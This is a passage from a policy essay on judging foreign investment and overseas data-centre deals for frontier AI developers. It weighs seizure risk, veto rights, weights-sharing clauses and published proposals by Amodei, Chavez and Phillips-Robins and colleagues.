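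A veto over where future data centres are built would change the verdict. On Phillips-Robins and colleagues' figures, a year's delay to a one-gigawatt American site would cost about $5.5bn, more than half of the fund's investment. The fund could threaten to cause that loss by withholding its approval, which no other investor could give instead. The developer should refuse to grant the veto even to a friendly democracy, because a less friendly government could inherit it.

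An American company would run a **500-megawatt inference site** in an autocracy, and a developer would use it to serve its newest model. At 2 kilowatts per chip, it would hold about 250,000. If the site opened in early 2028 with the newest chips and Epoch AI's trend held, it would have between a sixth and a fifth of the largest site's computing power. The local government could cut the power within minutes, and nobody could remove the chips without the government's consent.

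In the same model, the site would earn just under $1bn a month when new. If the developer could move half of the work to spare capacity elsewhere at once and rent capacity for the rest within six months, a sudden closure would cost it about $3bn. If it had no spare capacity and needed two years to build some, the closure would cost up to $23bn.

Suppose also that the location offers the 3.5% advantage that the UAE had before the war, worth about $1.75bn on a site of this size. The developer would then come out ahead unless the chance of a closure was above about 60% with the spare capacity, or 8% without it. These thresholds cover only the developer's money, so the danger to everyone else has to be judged separately.

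The deal as drafted fails because it would give a government that could open the servers a way to get the newest model's weights. It would pass if the site were allowed to run only models no stronger than the best public ones. The operator could forward harder requests to another country. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that the delay from distance hardly matters for most uses of AI today, although it may matter more for robots and self-driving cars.

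With that rule, the deal only narrowly passes, because the host could still seize 250,000 chips and use them for surveillance or training its own models. A remote lock would widen the margin. Turning the site into a training cluster would make the deal fail again.

**A 20% anchor investment.** An autocratic state's fund offers a developer $20bn for 20% of its shares. The deal also requires the developer to build its main training campus in that country and give the government a copy of each new model's weights. Other investors together offer $8bn, too little to pay for the next model.

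The copy of the weights is reason enough to reject the deal. The developer would also depend on one state for its money and its main training site, and might not survive a break with that state. Removing the clause about the copy would not make the deal acceptable, because the government could still take weights and training code from the campus.

The verdict would change if the deal banned keeping the developer's training chips or frontier weights in any territory the investor's government controls. The fund would then have only a large shareholding, which would be acceptable if the shares carried no votes and the fund paid in full at the start. The developer would still have a reason to please the fund before its next funding round. If the fund cut its offer to $14bn in response to the ban, the developer would know that the campus and the weights had been worth $6bn to the fund, and could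 decide whether to train a smaller model instead.

The case for the original terms would be stronger if the investor were a democratic ally with good security. Another holder of the weights could make it harder for one government or company to keep the best models to itself. But the developer still couldn't take the copy back, and the copy would still exist after the government that promised to protect it had left office. Remote access for the ally's testers would provide some of the same protection against exclusive control, and the developer could end that access if the ally abused it.

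### How published proposals compare

Amodei draws a line between money and the supply chain, which rules out selling even data centres to the Chinese Communist Party. Applying that line would lead to the same verdict on the passive stake and the anchor investment. It is also quick to apply and hard to manipulate, because nobody has to estimate a probability.

Amodei's line misses leverage that comes through money, such as a veto attached to shares or an investor that the company will need again next year. It also doesn't clearly cover a dominant customer, like G42 at Cerebras. The companies that most need money will find the line hardest to keep to. According to Kurko, Amodei worried that Anthropic might not get the largest possible investments without agreeing to some of the things he wanted to avoid.

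Chavez's proposal is the closest to the test given here. He wants the United States to decide who gets advanced chips and models by looking at four things:

- how far the country's strategic interests match America's
- what it will use the AI for
- whether its institutions can enforce safeguards
- how large the site will be

He would enforce the conditions through agreements between governments, a standard programme of approved data centres with American inspection rights, and contracts between companies. The July 2026 rule let G42 buy chips for nine months, but its text included no comparable conditions, so it falls short of his standard.

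Chavez asks mainly whether a partner is safe for the United States. He warns that Gulf money could pull American companies and policy towards Gulf priorities, but his four criteria do not measure how much a developer would lose if the relationship ended. They also leave out the danger that the United States poses to its partners, which the test includes by applying the same questions to every state. His second criterion is weak where operators can easily repurpose the hardware, as at an inference site. He takes more account of delay than the test does. A country that waits two years for an American decision may buy Chinese systems instead, so a thorough review can leave the United States with less influence than a quick one.

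Phillips-Robins and colleagues are less concerned with individual deals than with where the world's computing power ends up. They want democracies to speed up permits and grid connections, and suggest that export rules could favour members of a democratic coalition. They would still work with the Gulf states but avoid relying on them too heavily. They argue that authoritarian governments are more likely to hide accidents, and that a clear democratic lead would reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety.

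Their approach shows that testing deals one at a time can miss the risk they create together. Suppose ten developers each put a tenth of their capacity in the same country. Each could survive losing its site, so all ten deals might pass. But the host could then shut down a tenth of the industry's capacity at once, and the developers would compete for the same spare chips to replace it. A reviewer should therefore add up all the capacity a state hosts, across all developers, before approving the next site.

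Their proposal depends too much on whether a country is a democracy. They acknowledge that allies understandably doubt American reliability, but still want the United States to lead the coalition. A data centre in Canada or Finland would be safer from seizure than one in the Gulf, but it would not have kept Fable 5 running in June.

Someone has to check that the conditions in all these proposals are met. Chips could report their location, independent auditors could inspect data centres, and operators could verify the identity of anyone renting a large amount of computing power. Congress could also create a special inspector general for technology deals abroad, modelled on the one that audited American spending in Afghanistan. An inspector with the power to demand documents from private companies could examine both the security of G42's chips and any conflict of interest among the officials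 who approved them. These checks suit deals that narrowly pass the test, because they reveal misuse while the United States can still withhold the next shipment, but they would come too late if someone had already copied a model's weights.

### Where the test can go wrong

The verdicts depend on probabilities that nobody has measured. No host government is known to have seized a frontier developer's chips, so there are no past cases from which to calculate how often it happens. Two careful reviewers could agree on every fact about the inference site and still reach opposite verdicts because one puts the chance of seizure at 1% and the other at 10%. They can at least calculate the probability at which the verdict would change, then debate whether the true probability is likely to be higher or lower.

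The test also comes from only six cases, and Abu Dhabi is a party to four of them. It has not yet been applied to any other deal. A state with less money and no American military bases might gain leverage in ways these cases do not show.

The people who know most about a deal usually want it to go ahead. A developer can exaggerate how badly it needs the money, a host government can invent a competing offer from China, and both can describe a large site as a small first phase. Amodei may have been right in 2025 that Anthropic would struggle without Gulf capital, but he also ran the company that wanted the money.

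Appeals to national security deserve the same suspicion. Matthew Tokson, the law professor who criticised Anthropic's Gulf investors, told The Intercept that AI companies have a commercial reason to present their success as a matter of national security, because doing so encourages Washington to regulate them lightly. Opponents of a deal can also have a stake in the outcome, especially if they work for a rival.

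Someone who gains nothing from the deal should therefore answer the questions, preferably in writing and before the parties agree on a price. Where no such person has access to the facts, a simple ban like Amodei's may work better than a careful test, because there is less to argue about. A ban would block some harmless deals, but people who stand to gain from a deal could use a flexible rule to approve a dangerous one.

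Judgements about governments can also go out of date before a contract ends. A reviewer who called the United States a dependable home for AI developers in early 2023 would have had good reasons, but would probably not have foreseen the Pentagon's action against Anthropic three years later. A ten-year hosting contract will outlast at least one government in most democracies, and perhaps a ruler in a monarchy. The reviewer should ask which safeguards would still work under a worse successor, and give no credit for any that depend on the goodwill of the people now in office.
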